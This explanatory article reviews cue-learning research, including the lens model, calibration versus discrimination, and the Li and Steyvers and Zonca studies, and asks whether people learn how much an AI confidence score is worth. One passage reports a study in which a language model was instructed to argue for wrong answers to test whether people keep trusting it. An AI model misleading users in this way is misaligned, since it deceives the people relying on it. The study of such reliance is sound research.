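# Do laboratory findings on cue learning hold for people who work with AI confidence scores?

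## What does a cue-learning experiment measure, and how is an AI confidence score like a cue?

Cue learning means learning from repeated cases how imperfect pieces of information, or cues, relate to an outcome. A doctor learns this way how well a cough predicts pneumonia. Psychologists have studied cue learning in laboratories since the 1950s, under the name multiple-cue probability learning. Participants predict an outcome from a few cues, see the actual outcome, and go on to the next case, often a hundred times or more.

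Many AI systems now show people at work a signal of this sort, an AI confidence score, which is a number for how likely the system's output is to be right. A program that reads chest X-rays may show "pneumonia, 87%", and one that screens posts for a social network may show "hate speech, 64%". These numbers can be too high, too low or nearly uninformative. People who see them every day might learn this from experience, as laboratory participants learn how well a cue predicts an outcome, or something about the work might prevent them from learning it. Which is more likely depends first on what the experiments measured.

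### A standard experiment

In 1965 Todd and Hammond showed 72 students at the University of Colorado a series of cards. Each card had a circle with a chord across it and a pointer on its rim. The size of the circle and the positions of the chord and pointer varied from card to card, and together they imperfectly predicted a number on the back. The students estimated the number for each card. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarises this experiment among 315 works.

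The three features of the card are cues, which are pieces of information that predict an outcome imperfectly. The number on the back is the criterion, the outcome that the cues predict. One group of students got outcome feedback, so they learned the true number after each estimate. Another group instead got cognitive feedback, which let them compare how heavily they had relied on each cue with how strongly each cue predicted the number. They did better than the students who got only outcome feedback. A third group got both kinds of feedback and did no better than the students who got cognitive feedback alone.

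Cue-learning tasks vary in form. Klayman (1983), in *Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, describes the common form as a few cues with arbitrary labels such as A and B, a criterion such as the length of a line, and a fixed rule that links them, plus some random error. The error is deliberate. Even a participant who had found the rule would miss on some trials, so participants can learn little from a single miss and have to infer the rule from many trials. Other versions have a yes-or-no outcome. *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems* describes a weather prediction task in which the participant sees one, two or three of four cards and answers "sunny" or "rainy". The square card predicts sun with a probability of 0.8, the diamond 0.6, the circle 0.4 and the triangle 0.2.

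Where the criterion is a number, researchers usually score people by achievement, the correlation between a person's judgments and the true outcomes over a run of trials. Achievement is 1 if the judgments rise and fall exactly in step with the outcomes and 0 if the two have nothing to do with each other. A low value can have several causes, and a formula from 1964, the lens model equation, separates them. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, used it to pool results from 78 papers:

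r<sub>a</sub> = G · R<sub>e</sub> · R<sub>s</sub> + C · √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) · √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

Here r<sub>a</sub> is achievement. R<sub>e</sub> is the predictability of the task, measured as the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts them. R<sub>s</sub> is the person's consistency, measured as the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best fits them. G, or matching, is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and it is high when the person's cue weights are similar to those that best predict the outcomes. The last term covers whatever both sums leave out, such as curved relations or cues that the researcher did not record. Karelaia and Hogarth mostly assume it is zero for designed experiments.

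An experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, also from 1965, illustrates the formula. Fifty-seven people each made 200 predictions from three cues. According to Holzworth's summary, the best possible achievement was .83, and the participants reached about .73. Their consistency was about .90, and their judgments correlated about .85 with the optimal ones. The .85 is the product of matching and consistency, so matching was roughly .94. The participants had found nearly the right weights, and lost more accuracy by applying them inconsistently than by having them wrong. More practice could not have raised their achievement above .83, because the cues contained no more information.

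The method goes back to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who treated perception as inference from unreliable cues. In 1951 he and Herma arranged for the heavier of two objects to turn up more often in one hand than in the other, by 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, and this alone produced an illusion about weight. Smedslund ran the first experiment with several cues in 1955 and found that learning was slow and inefficient, with large differences between people. Kenneth Hammond and his students then built a research programme on the method in the United States, as did Björkman and his student Berndt Brehmer in Sweden. By 1980 Brehmer had concluded, in a passage Klayman quotes, that people do not learn the best strategies from experience even with massive amounts of practice. This seems to conflict with the results of the 57 people who came within a tenth of the optimum, but the difference lies largely in the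 rules that the two sets of participants had to learn.

### The score as one cue among others

Suppose a social network's screening program marks a post as hate speech with a confidence score of 64%. A moderator reads the post and may see that the writer quotes a slur to condemn it. The score is one cue and the moderator's own reading is another. The criterion is whether the AI is right about this post. If someone appeals, a senior reviewer's ruling is outcome feedback. Reliance is how closely the moderator's decision follows the program's output, and it can be too high or too low given how informative the two cues are.

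This criterion is slightly odd because the moderator cares about the post. She can learn from a ruling on the post whether the AI was right, but only if she still knows the AI's output and its score. A moderator who hears weeks later that a post was harmless may therefore learn nothing about the score.

People also have expectations about what a confidence score means before they use it, whereas they have none about what the size of a circle predicts. Nearly everyone will expect an output at 90% to be safer than one at 60%. This expectation gives users a head start if it is right, but they have to unlearn it if it is wrong. There is also evidence that the direction of a cue matters by itself. Björkman found in 1965 that twelve-year-olds learned a rule better when the criterion rose with the cue than when it fell.

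The score also overlaps with the user's own reading. The program and the moderator look at the same post, and a plain insult will push both towards the same answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. Experimenters can remove this overlap, as Li and Steyvers (2026) did in *Learning to Trust* by giving participants only the score to judge from.

### Calibration and discrimination

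Confidence scores can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are right. If a score is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs marked 90% should be right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones, whatever its calibration. The table shows four invented AI systems that each get 150 of 200 outputs right. The last column gives the chance that a randomly picked right output has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination.

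| AI system | Outputs with the higher score | Outputs with the lower score | Average gap between score and share right | Chance that a right output outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% shown, 90 of 100 right | 60% shown, 60 of 100 right | 0 points | 0.70 |
| Overconfident | 95% shown, 90 of 100 right | 85% shown, 60 of 100 right | 15 points | 0.70 |
| Constant | 75% shown on all 200, 150 right | none | 0 points | 0.50 |
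| Reversed | 90% shown, 60 of 100 right | 60% shown, 90 of 100 right | 30 points | 0.30 |

Suppose the moderator wants to let an output through unchecked only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. If she trusts the overconfident system's scores, she lets all 200 outputs through, including 50 errors. Once she has learned that "85%" means about 60%, she checks the 100 outputs with that score and lets the rest through, with only ten errors among them. The reversed system would be just as useful if she learned that its lower scores mark the outputs more likely to be right. The constant system is perfectly calibrated, but however much experience she has with it, it can't help her choose what to check because it gives every output the same score.

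Experience can therefore make up for poor calibration, but poor discrimination limits how useful a score can be to anyone, much as R<sub>e</sub> limits achievement in the lens model equation. The older results are limited in how far they apply to AI scores because achievement is a correlation, which ignores constant error. A participant whose estimates were all 20 points too high would have the same achievement as one whose estimates were on target. High achievement therefore shows that people could tell likely cases from unlikely ones, but not that their estimates were at the right level, which matters a great deal to someone deciding which outputs to check.

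### Three claims that might carry over

EGAP's guide *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* uses a 2002 textbook's definition of external validity: "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes." All four differ between cue-learning experiments and work with AI confidence scores. The persons change from students to radiologists, and the setting changes from a quiet session to a work shift. The treatment changes from feedback on every trial to what may be only an occasional ruling. The outcome changes from a correlation to a decision about a patient or a post.

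"People learn cues" is also more than one finding, and the parts may fare differently outside the laboratory.

The broadest finding is that people can learn from repeated cases. Karelaia and Hogarth had before-and-after figures for 163 learning tasks, which averaged 103 trials. Achievement rose by .18 from the first block of trials to the last, a gain of 44% over the starting level. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts its material a little differently, at 249 task environments from 86 papers, and reports similar overall conclusions. The cause of the gain is less clear. After allowing for starting level and type of task, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people were helped by outcome feedback or by information about how they had been weighting the cues. Information about how the cues related to the criterion did help. The studies they compared differed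 in many other ways, so this is weak evidence against outcome feedback, but it is a reason not to assume that people who see outcomes will learn from them.

The experiments measure the speed of learning in trials with a known outcome, so they don't show how long learning takes at work, where a week may contain hundreds of such trials or none. In the experiment with 57 participants, people gave clearly different weights to the three cues, in the right order, after 40 trials. In a companion experiment, 29 nurses had the order right within 20 trials. Halfway through, the experimenters swapped the weights of the most useful cue and the useless one, and the nurses did not get the new order right until the third block of 20 trials. People whose AI system has just been updated are in a similar position to the nurses after the swap.

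The third part concerns what people fail to learn. Hoffman, Earle and Slovic used a rule in which the criterion depended on the sines of three cues, so it could rise and then fall as a cue increased. The best possible achievement was .94, but after 200 trials with feedback the average participant had reached only .21. Klayman, who reports the result, sums up thirty years of such work by calling people "absolutely terrible" at learning from noisy feedback, except that they are fairly good at learning straight-line rules. In another experiment, where two cues each rose with the criterion, participants passed .70, out of a possible .80, within 60 trials. The difference between these kinds of rule largely reconciles Brehmer's verdict with the better results.

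An ordinary confidence score is like the easy rules, since a higher number usually does mean a better chance of being right. But if a system gives very high scores to unfamiliar inputs that it gets wrong, the relation between score and accuracy bends at the top of the scale, and the user faces something closer to the rules that people failed to learn in the laboratory. Those failures seem more likely than the successes to carry over to work with AI scores, because they occurred even though people saw the outcome after every trial. Klayman would reply that the laboratory tasks were unnaturally hard. This is an argument about representative design, which means sampling an experiment's cases and conditions from the setting to which its results should apply.

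### Where people learn and where they apply it

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, distinguish the setting in which a person gathers experience from the setting in which the person uses it, which offers a way to compare the laboratory with the workplace. A learning environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, exactly or apart from random noise, and wicked if it differs systematically. Hogarth introduced the terms in 2001 with the story of a New York physician who diagnosed typhoid early by feeling his patients' tongues. His diagnoses were invariably right because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next.

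Their running example is a personnel manager who picks applicants by a test score and learns from how the recruits turn out. Her experience can mislead her in four ways, and each has a plausible parallel in work with an AI score:

- She never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. A moderator may likewise get rulings only on the posts that she removed, which is selective feedback.
- The pool of applicants changes without her knowledge. A hospital may start sending its X-ray program a different mix of patients.
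- The people she hires get excellent mentors, so they do well whatever the test was worth. In the same way a high risk score may prompt a treatment that prevents the predicted event, and the score then looks wrong.
- She goes by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with the job. The nearest parallel is a score that has no relation to whether the output is right.

A cue-learning experiment is almost by design a kind environment, because the same rule usually produces the first trial and the last. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a kind environment with a lot of noise can still be harder to predict in than some wicked ones. They also call kindness a necessary condition for accurate judgment. It is not sufficient, because people in the sine-rule experiment learned almost nothing even though learning and use matched. More cases will average out noise but may not reduce a systematic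 mismatch. People tend to assume a match, and even someone who knows that cases are missing has no obvious way to correct for them.

The framework deals with what information people get. It mostly leaves out how long an outcome takes to arrive and the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it, and both differ sharply between a psychology laboratory and a hospital ward. A full comparison has to cover at least four differences.

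| Difference | Typical cue-learning experiment | Work with an AI confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | One to three cues, named in advance | Scans, case files or posts, with many overlapping cues that the user must partly find alone |
| Number of cases | Tens to a few hundred trials, most of them informative | Often many cases, but possibly few in which a confident AI is wrong |
| Feedback | The true outcome, at once, after every judgment | Outcomes that may come late, for some cases only, or never |
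| Stakes | Points or small payments | Harm to patients, clients or users, and blame for the person who decided |

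## How well do people learn what an AI's confidence is worth in the laboratory?

The 200 people in Li and Steyvers's experiment faced none of the difficulties that work may add to cue learning. Their material was simple, they saw the true outcome after every trial, and mistakes cost them a cent. They learned what the AI's confidence was worth within minutes. If they had not, there would be little reason to expect people to learn it on a hospital ward. But the score they learned from was far more informative than one would guess from its numbers.

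### Fifty trials with an invented AI

Li and Steyvers recruited participants online and gave each of them 50 trials, which took about nine minutes. On every trial, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous, with a confidence score to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was correct or wrong and found out at once. The confidence score was the only useful information. Every colour had the same number of dots, so participants could not usefully judge the colours themselves, and the AI was right half the time, so answering "correct" on every trial did not help.

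Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence score. The standard score tended to be high on right answers and low on wrong ones. The overconfident score was higher than the standard score on both, and the underconfident score was lower on both. The reversed score was low on right answers and high on wrong ones.

| Kind of score | Typical score on a right answer | Typical score on a wrong answer | Accuracy at face value | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
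|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 97% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 75% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 3% | 42% | 69% |

The typical scores and the face-value column follow from the parameters that Li and Steyvers give, but do not appear in their paper. Someone who takes the score at face value calls the AI correct when the score is above 50% and wrong when it is below 50%, and guesses when it is exactly 50%.

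The gain with the standard score required little learning about what the score meant, because taking it at face value would have given 97% from the first trial. Yet participants accepted 48% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials. Most of what they had to learn was to use the score at all, and perhaps to stop relying on the dots.

The overconfident and underconfident scores are a better test of learning. Taking either score at face value gives the right decision on only 75% of trials. Participants finished at 87% and 88%, so they must have learned to read the numbers differently. With the overconfident score, they accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end, while still accepting 92% of its right ones. This is good evidence that people can correct for a score that is consistently too high or too low. However, they still made about four times as many mistakes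 as an ideal observer, who would be wrong on 3% of trials.

### How informative the score was

Li and Steyvers set the confidence scores for right and wrong answers far apart to promote learning. Their parameters can be used to calculate how much a given score was worth, though the paper does not include this calculation.

The calculation uses log-odds, or logits. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of that probability divided by its complement, so 50% has a logit of 0, 73% a logit of about 1 and 27% a logit of about −1. With the standard score, the logits on right answers followed a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The logits on wrong answers followed the same curve around −1. Because half the answers were right, the odds that an answer with logit x was right equal the height of the first curve at x divided by the height of the second. The logarithm of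 that ratio is:

[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / (2 · 0.5²) = 4x / 0.5 = 8x

The true log-odds were therefore eight times the log-odds of the displayed score. A displayed 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the log-odds by eight raises the odds to the eighth power, which gives about 26 to 1, so an answer marked 60% was right about 96% of the time, and one marked 40% about 4% of the time. Rounding to the nearest 10% hardly changes this. The "standard" score was thus very poorly calibrated. It separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but its values were much too close to 50%.

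In the next table, the standard deviation stays at 0.5 and the two means move closer together. The last column gives the measure of discrimination, on which 0.5 means no discrimination.

| Gap between the means | Share right at a displayed 60% | Accuracy of an ideal observer | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations (the experiment) | 96% | 98%, or 97% after rounding | 0.998 |
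| 2 standard deviations | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| 1 standard deviation | 69% | 69% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 60% | 60% | 0.64 |

Only the score in the bottom row is calibrated, and even an ideal observer could not get beyond 60% with it. A calibrated score can be more useful than that, but only if its values are more spread out.

The gap affects learning as well as final accuracy. With a gap of four standard deviations, a participant who has found the best rule sees it fail on about three trials in a hundred. With a gap of one, the same rule fails on about thirty-one in a hundred, and a sensible participant may well drop it after a run of failures. People would need more trials to learn such a score, so the figure of 50 trials is not a general estimate of how long it takes to learn what an AI's confidence is worth.

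### A model of the learning

Li and Steyvers also fitted a model of how participants' beliefs changed from trial to trial. It assumes that a person turns the displayed confidence c into a perceived chance v that the AI is right, by a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

The intercept b is baseline trust, which determines what the person believes when the AI shows 50%, because the logit of 50% is zero and so the second term is zero. The slope w is confidence sensitivity. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score at face value. If w = 0, the person ignores the score, and if w is negative, the person takes a higher score as a worse sign.

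After each trial the person compares the belief with the outcome. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is δ = g − v, and both quantities move in proportion to it:

new b = b + α<sub>b</sub> · δ

new w = w + α<sub>w</sub> · δ · log(c / (1 − c))

This is a Rescorla–Wagner rule, from research on conditioning, which makes learning proportional to surprise. The learning rates α measure how strongly a person reacts. Each person has four, because b and w have separate rates and each can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong on that trial. Because of the last factor in the second update, a person learns nothing about sensitivity from a score of 50% but can learn a lot from an extreme score.

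In a hypothetical trial with the overconfident score, a participant starts with baseline trust b = 0.6 and sensitivity w = 0.5, close to the average starting values that Li and Steyvers estimated. The AI shows 90% and is wrong. The participant had believed that the answer was 85% likely to be right, so the prediction error is −0.85. With the average learning rates for AI errors in that condition, 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, b falls to about 0.21 and w to about 0.41. The participant will then see the next answer scored at 90% as about 75% likely to be right. About two thirds of the change comes from the fall in baseline trust, which also lowers the participant's trust in the AI at moderate scores.

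By the model's estimates, participants initially believed the AI was about 65% accurate when it showed 50% confidence. They expected answers with higher scores to be better, but reacted only weakly to differences in the score. Over the 50 trials, their sensitivity to these differences rose from 0.45–0.65 to 2.7–2.9 for the three scores that were not reversed. Baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident score and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one.

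By the same arithmetic as before, an ideal observer would have a sensitivity of 8 for all three scores and a baseline trust of −8 for the overconfident one. Participants' average sensitivity was only about a third of the ideal. They still chose well, because a yes-or-no choice depends only on the score at which the perceived chance passes 50%. Participants' average values put that point at about 66% for the overconfident score, where the ideal was 73%, and at about 29% for the underconfident score, where the ideal was 27%.

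It is hard to tell from this how likely people thought the AI was to be right at a given score, because they never gave a number. The model treats the share of trials on which they answered "correct" as their belief, so a person who was sure of the rule but occasionally pressed the wrong key would look less sensitive than he was. Li and Steyvers also report that participants became better calibrated to the AI, but they inferred this from the same yes-or-no answers. With a score this informative, the share of "correct" answers nearly matches the belief, since the best response to a 96% chance is to say "correct" every time. With a weaker score, the two would differ more. Bets would give a better measure of belief. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), users stake up to 10 cents on an AI's answer, and the size of the stake indicates how far they trust it.

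The learning rates also call for some caution. With the overconfident score, baseline trust changed more after the AI's errors (0.46) than after its right answers (0.29), and with the underconfident score it changed more after right answers (0.51 against 0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people give priority to the most informative outcomes, such as a confident error by an overconfident AI. But participants could not know at the start which kind of score they had, and the model holds each person's rates constant over all 50 trials. The rates may therefore partly reflect the level of trust people ended up with rather than a strategy they used to learn.

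### The reversed score

With the reversed score, participants began below chance, at 42%, because they trusted the AI most when it was most likely to be wrong. Their later average of 69% combines people who learned how to use the score with people who did not. Li and Steyvers classed anyone who did not exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials as a non-learner. Non-learners made up 44% of the people with the reversed score and less than 15% of the people with each of the other three scores. If the non-learners were at chance, the learners must have averaged about 84%, almost as high as the results with the other scores.

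The learners ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they had learned to treat higher scores as worse. The non-learners ended at 0.01. Like most people, they had started out expecting higher scores to be better, and over 50 trials they lost that expectation but didn't learn the opposite. This failure is fairly benign in practice, because a person who ignores a reversed score loses the information in it but isn't misled into accepting the worst outputs.

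Some people learned to read the scale in reverse, while others gave up on it. In the model, the learners' sensitivity responded about thirty times as strongly to the AI's errors as the non-learners' did (learning rates of 0.50 and 0.015). This partly restates the division into two groups, since anyone whose sensitivity changed little will get a low learning rate, whatever the reason. Some non-learners may have been inattentive, and others may have thought of the reversal and dismissed it as absurd. The result agrees with the older finding that people learn a rule less easily when the criterion falls as the cue rises.

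All four scores have a straight-line relation to the truth on the log-odds scale, and so does every belief that the model can represent. Li and Steyvers did not test a score with a curved relation, such as one that is reliable up to 90% and poor above it. Such a score would be most like the curved rules that participants failed to learn in the older experiments, and Li and Steyvers's results give no reason to think that people would learn it.

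Li and Steyvers acknowledge three limits of their study. It had only fifty trials in one session, so it does not show whether the learning lasts or transfers to another task. Feedback was immediate, and they expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent. Participants also could not make an independent prediction, as people at work often can.

### A weaker signal and more to keep track of

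Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, gave people a harder task. In their first experiment, 46 participants estimated the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving and stated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, revised their answer and learned the correct direction. Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and another was 20 points less accurate. Two more were as accurate as the participant, but one was on average 20 points more confident and the other 20 points less. Another two differed in discrimination. The correlation between confidence and being right was 0.7 for one and zero for the other.

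Advice raised participants' accuracy from 42% to 51%, averaged over the seven advisers. Zonca and colleagues also computed the best answer anyone could have given on each trial with the information available so far. Participants fell furthest short of it with the advisers who could have helped them most, by 12 points with the more accurate adviser and by 8 points with the one whose confidence was informative.

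Participants corrected for an adviser's general over- or underconfidence, but much less than they should have. Advisers with higher average confidence influenced them more, even when those advisers were no more accurate. Li and Steyvers obtained a stronger result for the same kind of miscalibration. Participants also gave too little weight to changes in the adviser's confidence from trial to trial, though they used changes in their own confidence almost as well as the ideal model did.

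Discrimination was the hardest thing to learn. After each block, Zonca and colleagues asked participants how confident the adviser had been on average when it was right and when it was wrong. The answers did not differ significantly between the adviser whose confidence was informative and the one whose confidence was not. If roughly half the judgments are right, a correlation of 0.7 between confidence and accuracy corresponds to a gap of about two standard deviations between those averages. That is half the gap in Li and Steyvers's experiment, but still a strong signal. Participants' behaviour was a little better than their answers, since they followed confidence somewhat more when it was informative. Still, the result gives serious reason to doubt that users will learn from experience whether an AI's score is worth attending to.

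In a second experiment, 43 other people saw the adviser's accuracy, its average confidence and a graph of its confidence on right and wrong judgments before each block, along with the same figures for themselves. They could then tell the advisers apart, but overall they used the advice hardly any better. They did come somewhat closer to the ideal in how they responded to differences between the adviser's confidence and their own. This information resembles cognitive feedback, which had helped in the older cue-learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled. It probably helped less here because participants had already committed themselves to an answer. On average they moved only 36% of the way towards the adviser, when they should have moved about halfway towards advisers as accurate as themselves.

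People also differed a great deal in how much they gained from advice. Over both experiments, the third of participants who used advice best gained 13 points of accuracy on average. The third who used it worst gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisers and lost 4 points with the least accurate one.

### Learning how good an AI is overall

People can also learn an AI's overall track record without any confidence score, and very quickly if the contrast between AIs is extreme. In Li and Steyvers's model, this would amount to learning b alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation,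 they came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Their reliance tended to start high and fall with evidence of error, which fits the favourable starting beliefs that Li and Steyvers estimated.

Learning looks slower when people have to state how accurate they think the AI is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people ten trials on each of three tasks with a simulated AI. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then stated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

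Biswas and colleagues compared these statements with an ideal that treats a prior belief as a number of imagined earlier cases. Someone who starts at 70%, based on ten imagined cases, should move to 73% after a success and 64% after a failure. They estimated how many cases each person's prior belief counted as by asking in advance what the person would believe after one success or one failure. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as they should have. Beliefs also carried over from task to task. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, even though the AI's accuracy on grammar did not predict its accuracy on travel plans.

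Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the 7,200 belief statements did not change after feedback. The slope relating actual to ideal changes, where 1 would be ideal, was 0.494 over all statements but 0.949 among those that changed. People seem to have updated by about the right amount on some trials and not at all on most.

The second slope is less impressive than it sounds, because it leaves out every trial on which a person should have changed their stated belief and did not. But an unchanged number doesn't prove that the person's belief stayed the same. Someone who thinks in round tens will leave the slider at 70 when the ideal answer is 73, and someone who is bored will leave it there anyway. Biswas and colleagues say they cannot separate these possibilities from a real failure to learn using their data. They did find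 that people were more likely to change their statement the further an outcome was from it, as one would expect if people report only changes that seem large enough to matter. AI literacy, self-confidence and a general readiness to trust automation did not predict whose statements would stay the same.

Rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Among participants who changed their stated belief at least once, the average gap between that belief and the AI's actual accuracy shrank from about 30 points at the start of a task to 21 at the end. Among those who never changed it, the gap stayed at about 30, although they had seen outcomes just as surprising. Ten trials are few, and an AI whose accuracy goes from 30% to 90% between tasks is hard to track. But an error of 21 points would matter to the moderator who checks every output less than 80% likely to be right, while participants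 who only had to answer "correct" or "wrong" could do well despite it.

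## Does it matter that laboratory cues and tasks are artificial?

In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the dots were useless and only the score could help participants, which is not the case in any workplace. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such simplifications matter. The strongest critic of these simplifications was Brunswik, whose work started cue-learning research.

### Sampling people but not situations

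*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) sets out Brunswik's case against systematic design, the standard method of his day, in which the experimenter varies one or a few factors and holds everything else constant. Brunswik thought that this destroyed the relations between cues that people have adapted to. If all the objects in an experiment are equally far away, for example, the larger object always casts the larger image on the retina, and nobody can tell which of the two a participant is judging. Combining every value of one cue with every value of another has the opposite fault of removing correlations that exist outside the laboratory, and it can produce cases that never occur there.

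Brunswik also criticised psychologists for taking care over how many people they tested but generalising from a few invented situations to situations of every kind. He proposed representative design, in which researchers sample situations as carefully as people. For a study he published in 1944, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine for four weeks, stopped her at 180 random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

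The equivalent for confidence scores would be to interrupt a content moderator at random moments and ask how likely the AI is to be right about the post in front of her. This would be slow, and someone would have to determine the correct decision on each post. Researchers would also have to define the population of situations, a problem Brunswik conceded in his own study. Posts that users report and posts that a program selects are different populations, and the same score may be a more reliable guide in one than in the other.

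Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, proposed a compromise that let researchers go back to the laboratory. He separated a task's content from its formal properties, such as the number of cues, how their values are distributed, how the cues correlate and how well each predicts the criterion. Experimenters could invent their cases as long as these properties matched those of the real task. In 1987 Hammond and colleagues had 21 highway engineers judge the safety of 40 highways from ten cues, and took the properties of eight of the cues from highway department records.

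Dhami and colleagues examined 143 studies of how people weigh cues, 74 of them by researchers in Brunswik's tradition. Of those 74, 42 used invented cases, and at least 33 of the 42 combined the cue values in every possible way, which sets the correlations between cues to zero. Only three kept the natural correlations. The review left out learning experiments, so it can't show how artificial those are. It does suggest that even researchers who believed in representative design found it hard to practise. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, calls representative design a high methodological standard.

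Brunswik had no evidence that the choice of design changes results. Dhami and colleagues tried to compare the representative studies in their collection with the others, but there were too few. They then turned to research that had compared the two kinds of design directly, including research on how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, and concluded that design affects findings.

### The same score with a different share of errors

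With an AI score, some of the effect can be calculated. Take one of the weaker scores from the earlier calculation, where the scores on right and wrong answers lie one standard deviation apart on the log-odds scale. This describes how the scores are spread, but leaves open how often the AI is right. If x is the log-odds of the displayed score and p is the overall share of right answers, then:

log-odds that the answer is right = 2x + log(p / (1 − p))

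The last term is zero when the AI is right half the time, as in Li and Steyvers's experiment. It is about 2.2 when the AI is right nine times out of ten, so every score means something different in the two cases.

| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share right at a displayed 60% | 69% | 95% |
| Share right at a displayed 40% | 31% | 80% |
| Accuracy of accepting every output | 50% | 90% |
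| Best possible accuracy using the score | 69% | 90.1% |
| Displayed score at which an output is 80% likely to be right | 67% | 40% |

Discrimination is the same in both columns, but for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, the score adds 19 points of accuracy in the first column and almost nothing in the second. The score is still useful to the moderator who checks every output that is less than 80% likely to be right. When the AI is right 90% of the time, she should check outputs that score below 40%. She would then check 12% of the outputs and catch 38% of the errors. If she had learned her cut-off in a laboratory with the 50% system, she would check every output that scores below 67%. She would catch nearly all the errors, but she would have to check 83% of the outputs.

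The choice of cases can have a similar effect. Researchers studying how people react to confident errors may include many of them, because a natural sample would contain few. Participants then learn, correctly, that high scores are unreliable in the experiment.

The meaning participants learn to give a score therefore depends on the mix of cases they saw, but their ability to adjust to a mix may be more general.

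### Finding the cues

Klayman also objected that participants in cue-learning experiments only have to weigh the cues they are given, whereas people outside the laboratory must first find them. He argued that finding cues matters more than weighing them, because leaving out a useful cue harms a prediction more than giving it the wrong weight.

In a study reported in 1983, 12 students predicted where a moving point would stop on a screen with geometric figures on it. Six cues determined the answer. Two of them, the size and shape of a figure, were obvious, but the students had to discover the other four, such as how closely the point would pass a figure and whether it was moving left or right. The figures also had conspicuous patterns that did not affect the answer. The students spent about ten hours on the task over seven days, alternating between designing their own trials and taking tests.

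Their predictions improved gradually, and most of the students were still improving at the last session. Six of them wrote hints for an imaginary newcomer after each day. Over time, these six included more of the valid cues in their hints, but they hardly ever mentioned how much one cue mattered compared with another. In a later article, *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments*, Klayman (1988) reported two studies in which 36 students also used outcome feedback to discover cues. The students discovered cues more effectively when they could design their own trials.

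People who work with AI scores often need to discover which features of a case make a score more or less reliable. A moderator might find that "90%" is reliable for plain insults and nearly useless for sarcasm. Li and Steyvers's participants could not learn anything of this kind, because the AI's errors were unrelated to how the dots looked. Their task was easier than real work because they did not have to search for cues, but they also lacked the context from which an experienced user might learn when to doubt a high score.

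Klayman's results don't show that moderators will make such discoveries. His students saw an outcome after every trial, and the 1983 task had no randomness. Many people who work with an AI system may also be unable to test it on cases of their own. A smaller difference is that laboratory cues have arbitrary labels, whereas users already have expectations about a confidence score.

### When a simple task is enough

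Defenders of simple tasks can reply that the tasks were never meant to resemble work. Systematic design puts internal validity first, the assurance that one thing caused another. Without it, an experiment has no finding to generalise. Li and Steyvers's identical dots served this purpose well. If the dots had been informative, participants might have improved by getting better at judging them, which would have been hard to separate from learning about the score. On this view, a simple task isolates a mechanism, and other studies have to measure how large its effect is at work.

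This reply is good when the claim is that people are able to do something. Li and Steyvers showed that people can learn to correct an overconfident score, and that remains true even though the task was artificial. The reply also works fairly well for the direction of an effect, provided that the workplace has the conditions the mechanism depends on. For example, Li and Steyvers's model predicts that users learn nothing from a case whose outcome they never hear, because without an outcome there is no prediction error.

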